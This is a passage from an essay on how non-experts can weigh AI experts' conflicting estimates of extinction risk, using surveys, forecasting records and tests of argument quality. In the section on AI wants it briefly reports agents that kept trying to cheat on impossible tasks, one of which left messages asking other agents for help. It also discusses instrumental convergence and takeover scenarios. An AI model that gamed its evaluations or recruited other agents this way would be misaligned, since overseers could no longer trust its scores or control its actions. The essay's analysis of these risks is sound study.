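- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of them, including through degrees and other credentials
- what interests or biases might distort their opinion
- how often they have been right before

A novice can check experts' credentials, interests and track records without following the debate itself, but has to follow it to judge how they argue. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that such cues reliably lead laypeople to better-justified judgements. They are hard to apply to AI risk because both sides include distinguished people and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

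### How many experts agree

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert might have noticed the first one's mistake. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. If experts X and Y both believe a claim, a novice should multiply the odds on the claim by:

(chance X believes it if it's true ÷ chance X believes it if it's false) × (chance Y then agrees if it's true ÷ chance Y then agrees if it's false)

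If Y copies X every time, the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 40% of the time both when X is right and when X is wrong. But if Y agrees 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects the principle that opinions which aren't independent add no evidence. He thinks Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower could add evidence by choosing carefully whom to follow. If a student compared five teachers before picking one, her choice is some evidence about that teacher, even if she now repeats everything the teacher says.

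Goldman thinks counting experts may settle a dispute when nearly all of them are on one side. AI researchers are much more divided. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Most still rejected both extremes, so an outsider who accepts an estimate of 0.01% or 99% is trusting a minority and needs a reason to.

Majority support for a policy wouldn't establish how likely extinction is either. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, but someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2% could easily be among them.

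### What credentials certify

Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, in which a university gives someone a doctorate when its staff are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts the staff consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone understands how to build and train AI systems, but only a small part of the extinction question depends on that. The highest credentials don't settle the matter either. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, and LeCun disagrees with the other two about the danger.

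Goldman also distinguishes knowing the answers to a field's main questions from knowing the evidence and arguments about them. Nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, so for now an expert on extinction risk can only be someone who knows the arguments well.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. About two thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

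| Term | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% |
| Markov random fields (a way to model related variables) | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (fitting a model to its training data) | 43% |
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AIs that outperform people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |

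Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. It is the idea behind MIRI's reply that an AI needs no evolved drive to dominate. In Field's detailed results, 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well and about another 16% knew a little about it, so the abstract's statement that only 21% had heard of it is mistaken.

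Experts who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Those who knew instrumental convergence were also less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field calls the relationship between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but these figures don't support that.

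Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, the most worried experts' views should carry more weight, because they have seen arguments the others have missed.

The other possibility is that people who are already worried go on to read about AI safety, while people who find the first argument unconvincing stop reading and never learn the terminology. People who know what a natal chart is are more likely to believe in astrology, and people who know what a reproduction number is are more likely to worry about epidemics. Knowing the term can therefore go with a belief whether the belief is unfounded, as with astrology, or well founded, as with epidemics.

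The safety researchers could also account for much of the correlation, because they know these terms from their work and were far more worried than everyone else. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. A correlation calculated without them would be a better test of Field's explanation.

In a small experiment within Field's survey, each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is evidence against the idea that ignorance is the main problem, but only weak evidence, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and 24 of the 111 participants dropped out before the last part of the survey.

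Ignorance can't explain all scepticism, because the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration knew the arguments well and were still unconvinced. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Most of the experts Field surveyed were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Not recognising a technical term is a poor reason to dismiss an expert on either side, because it's clearly common among capable researchers. In the same survey, more than 40% of the whole sample were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard textbook topic. The most worried experts knew slightly less about practical machine learning, but that gives sceptics little reason to dismiss their opinions.

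The two camps also overlap. Field found that 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both.

### People who join a field because they are worried

In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The table compares their answers with those of AI researchers and of the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed before their event.

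| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, March 2026 | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The groups didn't answer quite the same question. The safety leaders considered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, which should raise their answers, but only until 2100, which should lower them. The researchers considered AI alone and had no end date. Kestin and Soares asked their audience to assume that companies would carry on largely unimpeded. AI also improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026. These differences could explain some of the gap, but they don't easily explain why none of the 59 safety leaders answered below 5%, while a quarter of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey answered 1% or less.

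Most leaders in AI safety thought AI was dangerous before they took the role, so their worry isn't independent evidence of the danger. Suppose 1,000 people look into the arguments, and 150 become seriously worried if the danger is real, but only 50 if it isn't. The worried people take jobs in AI safety and the others don't. A poll of AI safety workers will then find nearly all of them worried whether or not the danger is real, so the result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it is almost no evidence either way.

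In this example, the share of readers who became worried is the useful number, because it would be 15% if the danger were real and 5% if it were not. But calculating that share requires counting the 850 or 950 people who looked into the question and moved on, and nobody keeps a list of them.

People who attend the same meetings also influence one another. One critic complained that the summit's organisers had invited people who already shared a broad outlook, recommended memos by prominent members of the group, and then polled the attendees. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the critic overstated the effect.

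None of this makes AI safety researchers wrong, and they are still the best people to ask whether a particular safety technique works. Their opinions about the overall danger are most informative when they change in a direction that selection can't explain. If many of them concluded after years of work that the risk was small, an outsider should take that seriously. Such a shift was also one of the events that would have most reassured the concerned participants in the 2023 study.

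The staff of AI companies are a less obvious example of selection. When Coxon resigned, he said that the developers of AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the mission of developing AI without a catastrophe, and the Hindustan Times notes that this attracted many employees who shared it. Some of them were therefore worried before they saw the newest systems. It would be more informative to know whether their estimates of the risk rose after they started work.

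Selection affects the sceptical side too. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone may choose not to spend a career building it, so surveys of AI researchers probably miss some of the most worried people. Superforecasters earned their title on short-range questions, where assuming that little will change is usually right. That habit may mislead them about extinction risk, even if it works well in general.

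### Who gains from saying what

If one of two experts has a reason to mislead and the other doesn't, Goldman thinks a novice should put more trust in the other. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Among the studies that nonprofit organisations had funded, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, but among those that drug companies had funded, only 5% did. (Some of this gap might be selection, if companies mostly paid for studies of drugs they already expected to do well.)

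Both sides of the dispute over AI risk have something to gain. People often suspect AI companies of using talk of extinction as marketing, and accuse sceptics in the industry of protecting their investments. The table shows what someone might gain or lose by each kind of statement.

| Statement | What the speaker might gain | What the speaker might lose |
|---|---|---|
| The head of an AI company warns of catastrophe | The product sounds powerful, and new rules might burden smaller rivals | Customers take fright, and the rules also apply to the company |
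| An investor in AI calls the risk negligible | Governments are less likely to interfere | Their reputation, if there is a disaster |
| A safety researcher calls the risk high | Donors keep paying for safety research | Better-paid work elsewhere, and their credibility if nothing happens |
| An academic calls the risk speculative | Attention and money for other problems | Grants from donors who are worried about AI |

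People can therefore attribute almost any statement about AI risk to bad motives, but they can usually also point to a motive for not making it. Goldman's rule doesn't help much when both experts have interests at stake, unless one clearly has more to gain than the other.

Even a strong motive only weakens someone's testimony. Suppose an unbiased expert would call the risk high 80% of the time if it is high and 20% of the time if it is low, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose the expert's salary depends on the risk being high, and this turns half of their would-be "low" answers into "high". They will then say "high" 90% of the time if the risk is high and 60% of the time if it is low, so the ratio drops to 1.5. Their warning is now only slight evidence of danger, but it still isn't evidence of safety.

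The same expert is still four times as likely to call the risk low when it is low as when it is high (40% against 10%). The motive makes such statements rarer but no less reliable. This is why people pay attention when a safety researcher says the danger is exaggerated or an AI investor says it is serious.

Coxon and Hubinger both seemed to speak against their employer's interests, but to different degrees. Coxon gave up his job, so money probably doesn't explain his warning. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, and his job is to make its systems safe, so a high risk also makes his work look more important. In the interviews SMARTmania covered, Neel Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work there directly reduced the risks, while Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Their choices are good evidence that they mean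 what they say, but they could still be wrong about the size of the risk.

Sponsors of research on the dispute also have interests. An AI safety fellowship funded the survey from which Field concluded that some sceptics may not know the safety literature. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post in which Hanania concluded that the experts can't agree on anything. Open Philanthropy, which is worried about AI risk, funded the 2023 adversarial collaboration, but the sceptics who took part were about as unconcerned at the end as at the start. The numbers are public in all three cases, so checking whether they support the conclusion is more useful than guessing at the sponsor's influence.

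Goldman is more troubled by biases that affect a whole field, because a novice's second opinion will have the same bias. Researchers competing for money may get used to overstating their evidence to outsiders. Alignment researchers could exaggerate the danger of AI, and other AI researchers could exaggerate how well they understand their own systems.

### Who has been right before

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess can later become easy to check. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130. Today only an astronomer can say whether it will happen, but on the day anyone there can see whether it does. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

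Nobody can build a track record of this kind by forecasting extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar problem with predicting when AGI will arrive, and recommends tracking forecasters on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. The 2022 existential-risk tournament has now produced some results of this sort, with 38 of its 172 questions resolved by mid-2025.

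The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

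Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to the progress that actually happened:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
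| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they favour the experts' forecasts by between 2 and 4 to 1, not much more than one result would alone. Multiplying the four ratios would wrongly give about 65 to 1.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. In both fields the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

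Experts have continued to underestimate AI since then. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so that score meant solving five, but the panel hadn't expected it for another five years.

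These errors are a good reason to expect faster AI progress than either group forecast, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the result will be dangerous. Even when the tournament's superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimates of extinction risk stayed far below the experts'.

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An outsider therefore can't use these results to argue that good forecasters dismiss the danger, or that they take it seriously. The test may still have missed a relationship, since it covered only 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

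Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that the long-range forecasts of the participants most worried about AI were particularly extreme, but their short-range ones weren't. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence to confirm their views when there is little danger of being proved wrong. It also fits people who sincerely expect AI to become dangerous only after 2030, and so make ordinary forecasts for 2025. Sceptics, too, are in little danger of being proved wrong when they forecast 2100. The most worried participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, perhaps because they mostly talked to people who shared their concern.

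Nobody knows how far skill at forecasting three years ahead carries over to 2100, because nobody has checked forecasts made that far in advance. The success of the no-change rule is a reason to doubt that it carries over very far. That rule puts the chance of human extinction at zero every year, which has been right so far and would stay right until the year extinction happened. A forecaster who does well on short-range questions by expecting little change may fail to foresee extinction in the same way.

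The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1. Otherwise, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, so an outsider would learn very little about whom to trust.

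## How to tell whether a side answers counterarguments

Credentials, interests and track records give an outsider little reason to prefer either side's estimate of extinction risk. The remaining evidence on Goldman's list is how well each expert argues and answers the other, which takes more effort to use because the outsider has to follow the debate.

### Who rebuts whom

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can give a novice good reason to believe something. The direct way is to check the premises and see that they support the conclusion. This rarely works when experts disagree, because a novice can't check most of the premises. The indirect way is to watch how the experts argue and infer which one knows more.

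Suppose an alignment researcher offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence a sceptic presents, while the sceptic doesn't answer the researcher's evidence. A novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but one explanation for the pattern is that the researcher knows the subject better, which would make the researcher more likely to be right. Goldman calls this advantage "dialectical superiority" and treats it as an inconclusive sign of expertise.

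An unanswered objection is weak evidence that an expert is wrong, because well-informed experts also leave objections unanswered, and the better-informed expert isn't always right. Suppose the better informed of two experts leaves an objection unanswered 20% of the time and the less informed one 50% of the time. A novice with no idea which is which sees expert X leave one unanswered. The chance that the other expert, Y, is better informed is now 71% (50 ÷ 70). If the better-informed expert is right in 70% of such disputes, the chance that Y is right has risen only from 50% to 59%.

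One objection to this approach is that it rewards debating skill, and Goldman partly agrees. Quick, smooth replies can come from someone who has thought the matter through, but also from skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses. When the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI, Pinker objected that such events are confrontational and don't help anyone find the truth. Alexander agrees in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Written exchanges are better evidence because speed and charm matter less, and because someone who has had a month to answer an objection can't blame a poor answer on lack of time.

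Even in writing, a fluent expert can always say something in reply, and it often takes expertise to tell whether the reply is any good. Outsiders can therefore notice silence or a change of subject more reliably than they can judge a rebuttal. This only works with the original exchange, since a newspaper summary may leave out the reply they are looking for.

### Layers of argument

*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) offers a way to judge how far into a debate someone has got. Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician who doesn't claim any expertise on AI risk, describes arguments on big questions as coming in layers. The first layer is whatever occurs to people when they first think about the subject, the second is the standard rejoinders, and the third is the replies to those rejoinders. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat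 a first-layer argument whose answer anyone could look up in seconds.

Until recently, by his own account, Gowers was doing much the same thing about AI. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had publicly asked for a well-known scientist to press him on why credible people fear that AI could kill everyone. The recording had some sound problems, but Gowers thinks the main reason nobody released it was probably that he had offered little beyond first-layer arguments, which didn't interest Yudkowsky. He began reading seriously about the subject in 2026, after agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. Part of him had avoided it because he was afraid of the moral responsibilities he might discover.

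His admission is a warning that even a brilliant scientist may hold a confident view of AI risk after thinking about it only briefly, whether or not that scientist is worried.

But the number of layers someone has mastered doesn't show that they are right, since astrologers also have answers to common objections. Climate scientists have answered the common first-layer objections with measurements, whereas many of the standard answers about AI are just further arguments, some of which could be wrong. Someone who still holds a first-layer objection after hearing the usual answer may be correct, as long as they can explain what is wrong with that answer.

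### Three layers on whether AI wants anything

Gowers's main argument in the lost conversation was that an AI couldn't want to kill us unless it had wants, and that it was far from clear that it would have any. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* gives a blunter version of this first-layer argument, that AI can't decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind and so can't decide anything.

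The standard rejoinder is that the danger doesn't depend on feelings. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is between you and your dictionary, since it will beat you in either case. Gowers now defines a want as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", according to Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*. In Cheung's summary, Gowers breaks the risk into three parts:

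P(doom) = P(W) × P(K, given W) × P(A, given K and W)

W stands for AI having wants, K for AI wanting us dead, and A for AI being able to kill us. Gowers puts P(W) at "basically 100%" and cites the Hugging Face incident. That test was a good one for persistence because, by its designers' estimate, 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to Cheung, agents given an impossible task kept looking for a way to cheat, and one found a way to leave messages asking other agents for help. By Gowers's definition, these agents wanted a good score.

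This is a good answer to the first-layer objection, but it resolves less of the dispute than it seems to. If W is defined loosely enough to make P(W) nearly 100%, the whole dispute is then about P(K), and agents that wanted a good score are very little evidence that any AI will want people dead. If P(A) is 50%, for example, the total risk is half of P(K), so it is 0.5% for someone who puts P(K) at 1% and 20% for someone who puts it at 40%.

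Sceptics have several replies to the rejoinder, which form the third layer. In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown relays one from an AI practitioner who writes as Sam. Older systems learned by trial and error which action earned the most reward in each situation, and could fairly be said to want things. But such training needs more data and time as the world gets more complicated, and Sam says it has only ever converged in narrow settings such as simple video games. So Stockfish may be a poor guide to AI in the open world. The Hugging Face agents are evidence against this, since they pursued a score for days through a messy network of real computers, although they never had to act in the physical world.

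The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne grant that AIs may desire power but question whether they would desire it strongly enough to seek our extinction. A state can want power without destroying every rival, for instance because it gives some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. This objection is directly about K, so it is more relevant than arguments about minds. The fourth-layer reply is that states also hold back because their rivals can retaliate, and a far stronger AI would not have that reason. An AI could also kill people as a side effect, without wanting them dead, which is a risk that the three-part formula leaves out.

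The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* rejects the rejoinder that whether an AI is conscious and really wants things is irrelevant to predicting what it will do. To make this a strong objection, a critic would have to name something dangerous that a system with feelings would do but an equally capable system without them wouldn't.

In contrast, Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition but still accepts that there is reason for concern, arguing that software doesn't have to be autonomous to do terrible damage. Its two authors no longer treat the absence of wants as a reason to relax, which is a sign that they have understood the second layer.

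### Seven things to look for

Outsiders can check the following without deciding who is right about AI. The examples are invented, and either side could supply any of them.

| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the strongest objection that opponents have published | A sceptic who says AI has no wants explains why goal-directed behaviour isn't dangerous enough | The sceptic refutes only the plots of films |
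| Replies to what was said, so that the reply would damage the actual claim if it were true | Ana says an AI would still need people to run power stations, and Tom explains how robots could replace them | Tom replies that AI is improving very fast |
| Concedes specific points | "You're right that the researchers planted that goal, so I'll stop calling it spontaneous." | "Of course, nobody can be certain about the future." |
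| Says in advance what would change their mind | "If evaluators find nothing by 2030, I'll halve my estimate." | "I'd change my mind if I saw real evidence." |
| Separates the claim from the claimant's motives | "She does need the funding, but here is the flaw in her experiment." | "She works in AI safety, so she would say that." |
| Keeps the claim fixed under pressure | "I can't defend extinction by 2030 any more. I now say 2060." | Tom predicts extinction, defends only costly cyberattacks when challenged, then predicts extinction again |
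| Corrects errors publicly | A forecaster who said AI had hit a ceiling writes that it hadn't | The forecaster announces a new ceiling and never mentions the old one |

Each of the seven can mislead. People disagree about which objection is strongest, and each side tends to pick one it can answer. It is safer to ask a side's opponents which objection they most want answered.

A point-by-point reply can look thorough and still leave a point unanswered. Pinker wrote that intelligence isn't a single quantity, and that any system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander quotes this in full and answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will be more intelligent than humans. That addresses Pinker's first point, but not how much the need for experiments would slow a superintelligence down. Readers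 can notice the omission because Alexander quoted Pinker's own words, which is a good reason to prefer writers who quote the arguments they answer.

Speakers can make themselves seem fair by conceding a point that doesn't weaken their case. A concession is more informative when it makes their position harder to defend. A speaker who concedes nothing isn't necessarily ignoring counterarguments, because they may be right about every point that came up.

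The fourth test is hard to apply, as *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) explains. To avoid vague predictions, Philip Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited, but waiting doesn't work well when the forecast is that everyone will die. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller disasters, such as AI causing the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People will be able to observe whether these happen, and they may be informative about larger disasters. But a participant who names such an event has only promised to react to it, and people in the 2023 adversarial collaboration predicted their own reactions poorly.

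A sceptic can pass this test without any dates. In *against doom and pause ai*, segyges includes only arguments against AI doom that would considerably strengthen the case for doom if someone proved them wrong. This shows the other side which arguments to rebut.

Motives are the hardest to set aside because they affect how much someone's word is worth when nobody can check it, though they have no bearing on an argument that anyone can check. "They're just trying to scare us" was a common reaction among left-leaning critics when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* shares much of its readers' scepticism but warns them that this reaction comes too easily. Gary Marcus does better in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He thinks Coxon's claim about extinction is absurd, yet he begins by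 defending Coxon against false stories about his career and politics, and then separates what Coxon is in a position to know from what he isn't.

The best way to answer suspicions about people's motives is to cite others who don't share those motives. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, notes that people often dismiss such warnings as industry hype, and replies that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. The mathematician Terence Tao supported the letter but wasn't eligible to sign it because he had worked with AI companies. This is a convincing reply to the charge that AI's abilities are hyped, but it does much less to answer doubts about extinction, on which mathematicians have no special insight.

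People who change their claim under pressure often follow a pattern called motte-and-bailey. They make a bold claim, retreat to a modest one when someone challenges it, and return to the bold one once the challenger has gone. *varieties of doom* describes the word "doom" as a seven-way version of this, because it covers outcomes both better and worse than death. Someone who loses an argument about one outcome can shift their anxiety to another, which the essay says is a large part of why discussion so rarely changes anyone's mind.

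An honest revision can look like a retreat, however. The Hinternet accuses AI "enthusiasts", including Yudkowsky and Soares, of something close to a motte-and-bailey, first predicting that AI will develop malign intentions and then insisting that intentions are irrelevant. To prove this, a critic needs two dated passages from the same person, who must not have acknowledged the change in between. The Hinternet concedes that Yudkowsky never promoted the idea that machines were about to wake up, so the charge is weaker against him than against the group.

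Finally, public corrections can make careful people look bad. Someone who has published ten precise claims and corrected two will seem less reliable than someone who has never written anything precise enough to correct. Gowers now looks worse than other scientists who made the same first-layer argument and have kept quiet about it.

### Where the tests break down

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth from how long it would take to cool, and by 1897 he had settled on 20 to 40 million years. Geologists thought their rocks needed far longer, but for decades few of them could find a mistake in his physics. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin had wrongly assumed that heat moved through the Earth's interior only by conduction, as it does through a solid. An outsider who counted rebuttals would have sided with Kelvin, a brilliant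 advocate, over geologists who were right but couldn't answer him.

The geologists were right to keep disagreeing with Kelvin, because they had evidence of their own that didn't depend on finding a fault in his. Similarly, a sceptic who can't say what is wrong with the argument for AI takeover may still have good reasons for a low estimate of extinction risk, and a worried researcher who loses an argument about economics may still know something about how AI systems behave.

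People who argue well can pass most of the seven tests even when their view is false. A good barrister, for example, answers the strongest objection, concedes gracefully and never insults the witness. Talent helps least with two tests, saying in advance what would change one's mind and admitting it when that happens, because whether the advocate has to give way depends on events. Those two tests deserve the most weight, though on extinction they also take the longest to produce results.

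A side's failure to answer proves little by itself, since nobody has to reply to everyone who thinks the Earth is flat. Silence is harder to excuse when many experts hold the unanswered view. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering and suggested that such talk served tech companies. He doubts that the editors could have had the expertise to be so sure. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end the human species.

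Price concludes that the case for setting the concern aside has to be far stronger than the case for raising it. One objection is that people could then block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts assign to an AI disaster are nowhere near tiny.

He is right about which worries deserve a reply, but the principle is about what to do under uncertainty and doesn't make extinction any more probable. It also doesn't excuse bad arguments for concern, so readers should apply the seven tests equally strictly to both sides.

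The concerned side also declines to engage. If Gowers guessed correctly about his conversation with Yudkowsky, viewers missed a chance to see how well the standard replies stand up to an intelligent newcomer. Someone who thinks an objection is too weak to discuss can take a minute to link to an existing answer, so that outsiders can check that one exists.

Many weak objections create the opposite problem. If a critic publishes 40 and the other side has time to answer only ten, the critic seems to be winning because 30 go unanswered. Segyges rightly says that having a lot of arguments is no merit in itself. One remedy is to ask the critic for their best three objections and judge the critic by those. Another is to pick five of the 40 at random and look for published answers. If half of the 40 had no answer, the chance of finding answers to all five would be only about 2%.

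A side is most misleading when its theory can explain anything, because it then seems to have an answer to every counterargument. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) makes this accusation against the idea that AIs with very different goals will seek power and survival along the way. Arepo suspects that people have defined the idea too vaguely for it to have predicted anything. The charge is partly fair. "AIs will seek power" rules out very little until someone says how much power, in what circumstances and how soon. But "Capable AIs will get around obstacles" does rule out agents that give up when their task is impossible, and the Hugging Face agents didn't give up.

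Some sceptics have a theory with the same fault. Breakthrough Journal describes how, after each alarming incident, someone blames poor programming or bad security. That explanation may well be true every time, but it would also be true of an incident in which people permanently lost control of AI. Outsiders can ask either side what it would have said if the opposite had happened.

### Existing standards for good argument

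The Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst drew up ten rules for a "critical discussion", in which two people try to resolve a disagreement on its merits. Several match the tests above. People must attack the position their opponent actually holds, defend their own when asked, and withdraw it if they fail to defend it. They also may not stop each other from raising a point, which rules out personal attacks because these are a way of silencing someone.

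None of the ten rules requires anyone to look for the strongest objection or to say beforehand what would change their mind. The rules cover a discussion between two people who already agree on some starting points, so two people who share a false assumption can follow every rule and still agree on a false conclusion.

Political scientists score parliamentary speeches with the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger and colleagues published in 2003. Coders rate how fully speakers justify their demands and how respectfully they treat other people. On counterarguments, speakers score lowest if they ignore them, higher if they mention them only to belittle them, higher still if they mention them neutrally, and highest if they acknowledge their value. This scale is close to what an outsider wants to know about AI experts, but it mixes courtesy with substance. A speaker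 who praises every objection and answers none could score higher than Alexander. His letter takes up Pinker's arguments in order, but it would lose marks for respect because he then calls Pinker's writing on AI dishonorable and jokes about a duel.

Neither standard measures whether people who argue well are more often right. The nearest evidence comes from research on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and taking it seriously. Psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire, for example by asking whether people should revise their beliefs in response to new evidence. In 2013 Uriel Haran, Ilana Ritov and Barbara Mellers reported that people who scored higher estimated uncertain quantities more accurately because they gathered more information first. Mellers and other colleagues later found that high scorers were also more accurate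 in Tetlock's geopolitical forecasting tournaments, though the relationship was weak.

These studies support the seven tests only modestly. Agreeing on a questionnaire that people should change their minds is much easier than changing your own in public, and the studies used questions with known or near-term answers. Superforecasters also tend to score high on open-mindedness, yet in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI progress by more than the domain experts did.

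## How to state an opposing view fairly

People can't answer an argument properly until they have described it correctly. The usual mistake is to make an opposing view look worse than it is, but making it look better can also mislead.

### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

A straw man is a distorted version of an argument that is easier to refute than the original. LeCun, for example, thinks people can make AI safe by adding guardrails as it gradually improves. A critic who restates this as "nothing can go wrong" and then lists AI accidents has refuted a straw man.

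*Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) identified another form of the fallacy, in which a speaker picks a weak opponent, refutes that person's real argument, and implies that the whole side has lost. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) describes this as misrepresenting the strength of the opposition in general. Philosophers now call it the weak man. A sceptic might refute an anonymous post that predicts extinction within the year, and a worried researcher might refute someone who thinks AI is harmless because it has no body. Checking the quotations won't expose the problem, because they are accurate.

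A hollow man is a silly view that nobody in particular holds. Aikin and Casey (2014) say in *Don't Feed The Trolls* that the usual sign is a phrase like "some say", which lets the speaker avoid naming anyone.

They don't think these moves are always wrong. Refuting a bad argument is useful if many people believe it. The refutation becomes a fallacy when the speaker uses it to close the discussion or to suggest that the other side isn't worth hearing. A journalist can fairly explain that AI won't turn evil like a robot in a film, as long as the article doesn't imply that MIRI thinks it will.

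Aikin and Casey (2017) later pointed out in *Straw man* that an audience can detect a misrepresentation only if it knows the correct version. Newcomers to AI risk usually don't know it, but they can at least ask who holds the view, which exposes a hollow man, and whether others on that side cite that person as a good advocate, which often exposes a weak man.

### Steelmen

A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing argument, even if nobody on the other side has put it that way. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, considers steelmanning occasionally useful but a bad habit in most arguments, because it can replace what someone believes with what the writer finds plausible.

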